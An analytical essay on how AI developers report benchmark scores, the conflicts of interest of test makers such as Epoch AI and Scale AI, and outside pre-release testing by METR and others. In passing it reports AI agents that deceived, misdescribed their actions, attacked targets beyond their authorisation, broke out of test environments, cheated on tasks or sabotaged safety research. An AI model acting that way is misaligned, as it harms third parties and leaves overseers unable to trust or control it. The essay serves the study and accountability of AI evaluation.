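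A developer's choice of prompt can also raise its agent's score. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and produce clean code. The company published these instructions in full and said that it hadn't optimised them for the test. They resemble part of the prompt in its own coding product, so the result may fairly reflect what customers get. But other models might also have scored higher with the same instructions. Even with this help, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, slightly behind two Claude models.

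### Missing tasks

OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores for several models on only 477 of the 500 tasks, so its figures weren't strictly comparable with scores from companies that used all 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes leaving out tasks as fairly common among developers. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. The usual reasons were technical, such as incompatible software versions or tests that needed internet access.

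If a model solves 358 of the 477 tasks, its reported score is 75.1%. Its score on all 500 tasks would be 71.6% if it failed the 23 missing ones and 76.2% if it solved them. The reported score could therefore be up to 3.5 points too high or 1.1 points too low.

The real effect was probably smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own tests, and calculates that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The 477-task subset is weak evidence of bias, but it could still change the ranking of two models whose scores are a point apart. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by also reporting the score with the missing tasks counted as failures.

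OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported that it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

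Those nine tasks are unlikely to explain the lead. Even with full marks on all of them, Fable would have closed the gap only if it averaged below about 25% on the other tasks. The cost comparison is less convincing, because OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Models often score almost as well at a lower setting, and if Fable does, OpenAI could have compared Astra with a much cheaper Fable run.

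### Attempts and limits

Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt on SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of programs without their source code. It solved 99.2% at least once in four attempts. OpenAI reports both figures, but a company that published only one could make its model look nearly perfect or merely good, depending on which it chose. A customer who needs the job done on the first try should look at the single-attempt figure, while a test for dangerous capabilities should allow several attempts, because an attacker can try again.

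Averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise without raising its expected value. Anthropic, for example, averaged Claude Opus 4.5's SWE-bench Verified score over 5 runs and Opus 4.6's over 25.

Limits on time or steps can also hide ability. OpenAI built a small test from 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, so that Astra couldn't have learned the attacks in training. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. But Sol often ran into a limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into limits less often. Astra's score is about seven times 5.5% and 3.4 times 11.5%. OpenAI put 5.5% in the table and explained the limit in a footnote, so a reader who skips the notes will overestimate the improvement.

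If OpenAI had been deciding whether Sol was dangerous, the turn limit would have halved Sol's apparent skill. A tester can catch this problem by recording how many runs end at a limit, then repeating some of those runs without the limit.

### Rivals, graders and blank cells

A developer comparing its model with a rival's either copies a published score for the rival's model or runs the test itself. Copied scores can come from different settings, as on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that runs the test can use the same settings for both models, but it has less experience with the rival's model and less reason to try to get the best results from it.

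The scorer can add another bias. For HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself and had its own GPT-5.4 grade the replies. Anthropic likewise uses its own models to do the rating for its index of automated research, which estimates how much of the company's research its models carry out. A model might give higher scores to answers written in its own style, or miss the same errors as the model it is rating. Neither case is evidence that this happened. A developer could check by having people and a rival's model grade a random sample, then publishing how often the grades differ.

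A launch table can also leave out a competitor's higher score. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 67.0 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index but leaves the cell for Claude Fable 5.1 blank. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads the index with 70. Fable 5.1 came out only two days before Astra, so its score may not have been available when OpenAI made the table.

OpenAI did publish some unflattering comparisons. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 65.0% for Fable 5.1. In the same table, Astra also ranks behind three Claude models on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. Astra leads on three of the six coding measures, one of them an internal OpenAI test, yet OpenAI calls it "the best model for software engineering to date" on the same page. Someone who reads only that claim will get a stronger impression than the scores support.

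Internal tests are the hardest to check. The six rows on alignment cover behaviour such as exceeding permission or making misleading claims, and five of them have no score for any other company's model. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card barely explained the internal hallucination test and didn't give the number of test items.

### Scores that changed after publication

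By comparing archived copies of Astra's launch page, Forlini found that OpenAI had changed five measures within hours. The page's later state shows what became of them:

| Measure | First version | Revised version | By 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol on the recent Chrome flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |
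| Astra on coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Reuel and Hardy suggested that rerunning tests under different conditions can also be a way to maximise scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because settings often shift in the last days before a launch.

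Three of the five changes made Astra look better and two narrowed its lead over another model, so TNW overstates the pattern when it concludes that the changes mostly favoured Astra. OpenAI also reversed the two largest favourable changes. The episode is better evidence of hasty reporting than of a plan to inflate the scores.

It also shows that some of the differences mean little. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable's fall from 87.8% to 78% would be a difference of four problems. And if noise of a few points is normal, a hallucination rate of 4.2% isn't strong evidence without the number of test items and an error margin.

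### When developer and independent scores differ

Someone else can check a developer's self-reported score by running the same test, but a different result isn't enough to show bias. Even if the results match, the developer may have chosen the wrong test.

| Astra's result | OpenAI's figure | Independent result | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% with the Standard harness, 99.9% with the adapter | Harness |
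| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 60%, from Artificial Analysis | Chance or small differences in settings |
| Exceeding permission in a hacking test | 0%, compared with 48% for Sol | Worse than Sol in tests by the UK's AISI | Different situations |

ARC Prize reproduced OpenAI's score when it used OpenAI's context management, so the score was sound, but that doesn't settle whether it was fair to compare it with a rival's. On Terminal-Bench, the outside evaluator's score was higher than the developer's, the opposite of what we would expect if the developer had inflated its own score. Artificial Analysis uses 66 tasks, so the gap amounts to between one and two tasks.

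The results on exceeding permission matter more. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Astra never did in that test. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a simulation, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

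Both results can be correct. A developer that builds a test after an incident and works to prevent a repeat may improve the model's behaviour in that situation more than in others. OpenAI's 0% is therefore good evidence about the scenario it tested, but not enough to support its general claim that Astra stays within its limits.

An outsider who gets a different score from the developer's can rerun the test with the developer's settings. If that reproduces the developer's score, the settings explain the gap, and the next question is whether the developer used them for every model in the comparison. If the gap remains and is too large to be chance, the developer may have tested a different model version, made a mistake or picked an unusually good run.

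A pattern over many tests is more revealing than one gap. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least nine out of ten would favour the developer only about 1% of the time. This figure holds only if the tests are independent, and one shared setting could raise all ten scores without any attempt to mislead.

### What only the developer can do

A developer can test a model during training, when problems are easier to fix, and before its own staff start using it. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. An outside test that starts just before public release can't prevent earlier harm inside the company.

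Developers also see more than outsiders do. They can read a model's private reasoning, while ARC Prize had to pass Astra's reasoning from one request to the next in a form it couldn't read. They can also compare test results with real use. In its August system card, OpenAI reported that a new version of Sol did worse than the model it was replacing, GPT-5.5 Instant, on a test of long conversations about self-harm. 90.1% of Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the older model. An outsider could have run that test, but not the company's trials with users, which showed no such increase in bad replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

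A developer's expertise also matters. OpenAI's engineers knew how their models normally worked, so they noticed that the Standard harness was discarding reasoning. Their explanation served the company's interests, but ARC Prize could test it. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately on its leaderboard.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and findings against the developer's interest

A developer has little reason to invent a result that harms its own product, so its unfavorable findings are more believable than its favorable ones. A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the model after internal tests.

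*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised task without checking back. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, from Digital Trends, adds that the model sometimes turned to external tools or services when this could be unsafe. But it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

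The case shows that internal tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of them. It shows much less about how strict OpenAI's standard is. The press accounts don't include scores, the number of test runs or a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed.

The decision may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and the company was under scrutiny for several incidents in which its agents had broken out of their test environments. Releasing another model with the same tendency could have been worse for OpenAI than a delay. Appearing careful also has some value when politicians are considering new rules.

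OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the model's system card reports more failures to mention known obstacles and weaker resistance to some attempts to get round its safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it shows that shelving one release doesn't mean the next will be free of similar problems. Outside results were more favourable on cheating. The security startup Gray Swan, which says it pays for its public tests itself, found that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

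Cases like these also can't show how often a company finds a problem and doesn't publish it. A developer that publishes three unfavourable results may have found three or thirty. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI tests hard enough for dangerous abilities, because the published faults concerned the model's behaviour. The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of that, because OpenAI accepted a result that brought restrictions.

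### Disclosures that make a self-reported score checkable

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should go without an audit trail. It would include the results of benchmark audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks where one exists. Those items reveal whether the benchmark is sound. To check the developer's own choices, a reader also needs:

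- **The exact model.** The developer gives its version, states which safeguards were on, and says whether customers can use the same version.
- **The harness and prompts.** If the developer used its own harness, it also reports a score with a common one, for every model in the comparison.
- **All the effort settings it tried.** A table like ARC Prize's shows whether the best score is typical or a lucky exception.
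- **The list of tasks.** The developer explains each exclusion and gives a second score that counts the missing tasks as failures.
- **The attempts and the limits.** Readers need to know whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts, and how many runs ended because of a limit.
- **The source of rivals' scores.** For each one, the developer names who ran the test, with what settings and on what date.
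- **The grader.** If it is the developer's own model, a sample graded by someone else shows how far to trust it.
- **The tests it planned.** A list drawn up before the results came in, with a reason for each missing score, would expose selective omissions.
- **A record of changes.** Chen suggested that companies explain what changed in the assessment when they revise a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which is a natural place for this.
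- **The logs, or access for a reviewer.** The developer has the same options here as any other tester with public or secret tasks.

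## When the test maker depends on the developer

A benchmark score is usually more convincing if someone other than the developer wrote the test. But a nominally separate test maker may depend on the developer for money, tasks or access to models, and this can bias its work even if everyone involved is honest.

### Seven kinds of dependence

| Tie to a developer | Possible distortion | Evidence that would reveal it |
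|---|---|---|
| Funding | The maker drops a test or softens a finding that would embarrass the funder | The contract, the share of income from each developer, and a list of cut or delayed findings |
| Ownership of the tasks | The owner decides who else may use them | The licence, and a record of refused requests |
| Privileged access to tasks or answers | The developer tunes its model to tasks that its rivals can't see | Its lead shrinks on matched tasks that it has never had |
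| Sales of training data | Customers' models have practised on work by the test's own writers | Customers do better on the seller's test than on other tests |
| Staff movement and shares | Testers go easy on a past or future employer, or on a company they partly own | A register of past jobs, job offers and shareholdings, and a second review by someone without such ties |
| Free computing credits | The maker tests the donor's models more thoroughly, or avoids offending the donor | The value of each company's credits and the number of runs per model |
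| The need for access again | The tester delays or tones down criticism | Drafts showing the developer's requested changes, and a record of who lost access after a critical report |

Paying for a benchmark can help a developer even if the developer never sees a task. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that a sponsor may learn how a benchmark weights its parts before its competitors do. If the sponsor of a coding benchmark knew months ahead that half the score would come from security repairs, it could start training for them early. A fee that every developer pays on the same terms wouldn't create this advantage. The paper's simulation of the testing market doesn't yet include sponsorship, so it can't show how large the effect might be.

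Staff ties to developers are hard to avoid, because many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so they may still own part of a company when they start testing its models. Testers may also hope to work for that company later.

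The need for renewed access affects even testers who take no money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The resulting bias is the hardest kind to document, because a tester who expects retaliation may leave a criticism out of even the first draft.

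### FrontierMath from commission to apology

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, involved the first three ties at once. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has all of the problems, and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

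Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to make the company's involvement public. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't get permission in time, so readers of the announcement couldn't know who had paid.

On 20 December, OpenAI presented its new model o3 with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, compares this with less than 2% for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch AI now announced its partnership with OpenAI, having received permission shortly before the presentation, and credited OpenAI in its paper. It still didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

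Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI either. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI admits it didn't do so systematically. In January 2025, one of its contractors complained about this online. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) also includes a claim by Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics. She said six significant contributors had told her they were unaware OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most weren't sure they would have taken part had they known.

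Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. He also said Epoch AI could verify results independently using a holdout set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

Epoch AI's fuller account undercuts that reassurance. Epoch was still finalising the 50 holdout problems when it published the account, so nobody could yet have used them to verify anything. OpenAI was also going to receive the holdout questions, but not the solutions.

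Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. OpenAI has also commissioned a set of harder problems, presumably the later Tier 4. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra used Tier 4 to compare OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, and readers of such a comparison need to know about the funding.

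### What the FrontierMath case established

The funding, ownership, access and late disclosure are well established, because Epoch AI acknowledged them and had no reason to invent facts that embarrassed it. It also concedes that many contributors were unaware of the arrangement. Hong's stronger claim, that some might have refused to contribute had they known, rests on her conversations with six people.

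Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that its access raised the score. The jump from 2% to 25% made people suspicious, but a better model could also explain it. OpenAI hadn't answered Fortune's question about this when Meyer's article appeared, but an OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, wrote on social media that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

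McAleese's statement went further than the verbal agreement, which ruled out training on the problems but not adaptive reuse. A developer with its own copy of the problems can score experimental models as often as it likes without anyone else knowing, while rivals would have to ask Epoch AI to run each test. But his statement covered only two models, and outsiders can't check it.

The motive for the delay is also uncertain. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. Epoch AI says the contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership, and that it asked for this permission before the November announcement. OpenAI may have wanted the benchmark to look independent when o3 came out, or may have been slow to answer. Either way, OpenAI could decide when readers learned of its role, and a test maker shouldn't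 give that power to a company whose models it tests.

### Firms that sell training data and rank models

A data vendor can rank models made by several of its own customers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, use Scale AI as their main example. Scale AI's website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while its SEAL leaderboards ranked their models.

Bansal and Maini argue that such a firm has a financial reason to design tests around its clients' strengths. But it could also favour clients unintentionally by using similar prompts in its training data and its tests, which would give their models practice. And if the same experts write training answers and judge the test, they may also unintentionally prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

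Bansal and Maini tested the last of these effects with language models in place of human experts. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer 10,000 instructions, then trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies answered new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude both judged which copy answered each question better.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
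|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

When Bansal and Maini converted these votes to ratings like those on Chatbot Arena, changing the judge moved each copy's rating by 44 points. The copies were 7 points apart with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points apart with Claude.

The choice of judge clearly mattered, but it's less clear that both judges were biased. GPT-4o's 50.7% is well within one standard error (1.8 points) of an even split. Perhaps the copy trained on Claude's answers was somewhat better, and each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers. Or the two copies may have been equally good, and only Claude was biased. A third judge with no connection to either copy would have helped to settle this.

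The paper also calculates a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggests that the two may judge in different ways. These figures can't show which judge was more biased, because both come from the same difference of 93 votes (407 − 314 and 489 − 396). The two differences have to be equal because each judge voted on 803 pairs. The percentages differ only because the formula divides by each copy's total votes, and the copy trained on Claude's answers got more.

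The experiment also simplifies the real situation. Companies train on data from many sources, and human experts' answers vary more than repeated answers from one model. Bansal and Maini say they didn't see the effect in SEAL's rankings at the time.

I expect the judges' taste to matter less for agents that write code, because a test script usually decides whether an attempt passes. Practice on similar tasks probably matters more. An expert who has written 50 repair tasks for a client may reuse the same kinds of bugs and hidden requirements in a test.

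Scale AI keeps its prompts private and excludes models that may have seen them. This helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't address the fact that developers are its customers, or the similarities between the tasks it sells and those in its tests. Bansal and Maini suggest a published statement of financial incentives and a barrier between departments, like the one banks put between advisers and traders.

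If a vendor published its list of customers, outsiders could look for bias in its rankings. Suppose it ranks one model from each of ten companies, five of them customers. For each model, an outsider could subtract the average score on tests by unconnected makers from the score on the vendor's test. If being a customer made no difference, the customers' models would have the five largest differences only once in 252 times. That result would be a good reason for an outside review of the tasks, but it wouldn't prove favouritism, because the vendor's data might have taught the customers' models skills that its test rightly measures.

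### Who maintains and funds the shared frameworks

The same ties can affect the software framework that runs the tests, where bias could affect scores on hundreds of benchmarks instead of just one.

#### Inspect and Inspect Evals

AISI says that frontier developers contribute to Inspect's code. Their help is useful because they know best how their own models work. But it can also bias results, because a developer is more likely to notice a fault that lowers its own model's score than one that lowers a rival's. For example, OpenAI's engineers spotted the lost reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it affected their models. Each repair may be correct, but companies with many engineers will get more of their problems fixed.

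The public edit history shows who changed what, an advantage over private test software. Maintainers could also run a fixed set of tasks on several companies' models before and after a major change. If only the contributor's model improved, they would know to check whether the support for other models has the same fault.

A different group, the London non-profit Generality Labs, now maintains Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made benchmarks (Generality Labs, *Inspect Evals*, 2026). AISI, the Vector Institute and the non-profit Arcadia Impact contributed to its founding. The project's page doesn't name its current funders, so readers can't tell from it whether any developer helps pay for the work.

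Its earlier funding is better documented. AISI had paid Arcadia Impact to manage the library since January 2025. The contract was worth £53,000 for September to November of that year. According to Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, the team had asked for money for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It expected to have at most about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions by its own deadlines. Arcadia Impact asked for another $50,000, and individual grantmakers on the funding site Manifund provided it.

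The shortage could affect scores as much as a conflict of interest could. Staff at AISI and CAISI used the library, and its users reported crashes, badly configured tools and invalid passes that the software failed to detect. An overstretched team might leave such faults unfixed for months. It might also rely more on developers for fixes, since they have the resources to write them.

The appeal also describes an engineer who was to spend four to eight hours a week on Inspect Evals while working as a contractor for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this affected any test. As a simple precaution, someone else could review that engineer's changes to anything that could affect Anthropic's scores.

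Developers can also influence which benchmarks enter the library. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) lists the maintainers' selection criteria, one of which is a credible source, such as a major AI laboratory or an academic group. This criterion helps keep out careless work but also gives a benchmark from a large developer an advantage over an equally good one from an unknown team. The maintainers could show how much this matters by publishing a list of the benchmarks they rejected, with reasons.

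Generality Labs now accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. This policy gives the maintainers more control over what enters the library, and makes it more important to know how they choose contributors and whom those contributors work for.

#### Harbor

Harbor grew out of work at the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports computer science research. Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team* introduces its two leaders, Alex Shaw and Mike Merrill, as coming from the Laude Institute and Stanford University. The code was first in the institute's GitHub account and later moved to its own account, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

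The index's March 2026 record shows no file on governance or funding in Harbor's code repository. The project may well have rules and sponsors that it describes elsewhere, but someone who downloads Harbor to test an agent can't learn from the repository's files who may approve a change, or whether a developer or data vendor pays for the work.

Companies that rent out computing environments also have an interest in Harbor, which connects to at least eight such services. The example command in its instructions for cloud runs uses one of them, Daytona. These companies don't gain if one model beats another, so this tie is less worrying than money from a developer. It could still influence which service the software supports best, and a slow or unreliable service can make agents fail.

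Data vendors, which sell training tasks to developers, have a closer connection to the scores. Merrill and Shaw reported that several developers and data vendors had praised the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 as some of the best environments they had seen. Vendors' staff might also be good at writing benchmark tasks, but then the same people could write both the public test and a developer's private training set, in the same format. Harbor's registry could record each task's author, the author's employer, and whether that employer sells training tasks. Users could then recalculate a ranking without a vendor's tasks and see whether the vendor's customers rank lower.

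### What each remedy leaves unsolved

#### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the others are hard to check without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. It also recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, so it relies heavily on disclosure.

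Disclosing a tie to the developer doesn't remove it, and readers still can't tell how much to adjust a score for it. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems, is unusually frank. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and the company paid the $245.99 testing cost. The paper also calls its private test material "unfalsifiable by the reader". These disclosures give readers reason to be careful, but don't enable them to check the scores.

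Secrecy rules can also limit disclosure. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects covered. Only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, so outsiders may learn of a relationship only when METR publishes its findings.

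#### Written terms on training

A written contract would have been better than the verbal agreement on FrontierMath. It could name who may see the problems and require a log of every use. It should forbid the developer from training on the problems, imitating them, or using them to choose between versions of a model. A breach would then have legal consequences, and an employee who saw one would know what the company had promised.

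The test maker would still have to find out about a breach. The log would be on the developer's computers, and the developer could use a copy of the problems without logging that use. A small non-profit may also hesitate to sue the company that provides most of its funding.

#### A holdout that belongs to the tester

A tester doesn't have to rely on a developer's promise about tasks the developer has never received. The tester therefore has to own the holdout set, withhold both the questions and the answers from the developer, and fund the set with money from elsewhere. FrontierMath's planned holdout set fell short because OpenAI owned the problems and was to receive the questions, which its staff could have solved.

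A small holdout can detect only a large effect. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems that OpenAI had in full, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model solved 6 or fewer of the 50 holdout problems (12%).

A holdout also can't correct a biased choice of subject. If a sponsor persuades a test maker to concentrate on problems that suit the sponsor's models, the holdout will contain the same kind of problems. The tester will also expose the holdout to a commercial model's developer the first time it runs the model on those problems, unless it uses something like a secure enclave.

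#### Refusing payment

METR states on its website that it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Featured Research* also states that the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments.

METR's rules on individual donors have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding in total. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

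METR does accept free use of models, including for research unrelated to a particular evaluation, and Barnes openly listed this among its conflicting incentives. With more donations, METR could pay for its use of released models. But it can't buy access to unreleased ones, so it still needs the developer's cooperation even if it refuses the developer's money. Refusing that money also makes hiring harder, because METR competes for staff with AI companies that pay very high salaries.

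Apollo Research has the opposite policy. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the evaluation's result, and won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a client don't work on that client's evaluation.

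These rules remove the crudest incentives and give Apollo a more predictable income than donations might. But a client that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. The share of Apollo's income from its largest client would show how serious that threat is.

#### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated that this would come to $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have to move on to assessing a different company after a set period.

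An assessor could then criticise a company without losing a contract from it. But the companies together would still supply most of the money. If one of them paid a third of the budget, it could influence the fund by threatening to leave. The fund might also avoid assessors that the whole industry found too strict. A legal duty to contribute would reduce these problems. So would a board on which companies can't veto the choice of assessor, with a published record of who applied and who got the work.

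#### Public money

Public funding removes a developer's direct control over the test maker's budget, but it can be unreliable. AISI's support for Inspect Evals shrank while the library was gaining users and needing more maintenance. A multi-year contract would have made it easier to keep experienced staff and fix faults promptly.

Governments also have their own interests. They may want domestic companies to beat foreign rivals, or want to delay an awkward finding until after a trade deal. A publicly funded test maker therefore needs the right to publish without a minister's approval. Even a well-funded government tester has to ask for access unless the law requires developers to hand over their models before release.

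## Having an outsider test an agent before release

Before an outsider can test an unreleased agent, the tester and the developer have to agree on what the tester may examine, how long the tester has, and how much of the results the public can read.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations that METR published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three without any company's involvement. Those three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download.

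### What the two sides agree beforehand

Developers first have to decide what they want the outsider to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three possible jobs in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks.

An outsider may be able to check a developer's work with little access to the model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outsiders its methods and results and collecting their recommendations. Reviewers working this way can spot a weak method, but they can judge only the runs the developer shows them.

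The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That makes sense for trade secrets such as model weights, but the developer usually decides what is necessary, and a tester can't ask for a document it doesn't know about. A right to ask follow-up questions helps. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied five passages it had cut from the public version, according to METR (2026).

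The results also depend on which version of the model is tested. In 2023, METR's predecessor tested early versions of GPT-4 but never the one OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. A finding that the early versions lacked a dangerous skill was therefore weak evidence that the released version lacked it. The final version may exist for only a few days before launch, so a tester can start on an earlier version and repeat the most important tasks on the final one.

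A version that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks would be more harmful if it leaked, so a developer that provides one expects better security from the tester.

Access to the model's reasoning varies even within a single study. The UK's AISI has tested whether models used as research assistants sabotage safety research. It could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models it tested, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, but not GPT-5's. If GPT-5 had done a task badly on purpose, AISI would have been less likely to notice.

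Time is often the main constraint. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR got two days on OpenAI's premises to investigate. It found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited it back twice. METR still couldn't run the model most involved, which OpenAI had closed off access to. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such behaviour could take weeks or months, and would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff.

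### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. The access was good by the standards of such tests. METR received:

- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with safeguards removed
- the model's raw reasoning
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company

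METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the results. In one form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

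The curve becomes unreliable when a model passes most of the longest tasks, because the task length at which its success rate falls to half is then longer than any in the test. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and *β* is 0.5. A model that passes half of them has a horizon of 16 hours, but one that passes 80% has a horizon of 256 hours. If *β* were 1, the second horizon would be 64 hours. Small changes in how the tester scores a few long tasks can therefore change the estimate greatly.

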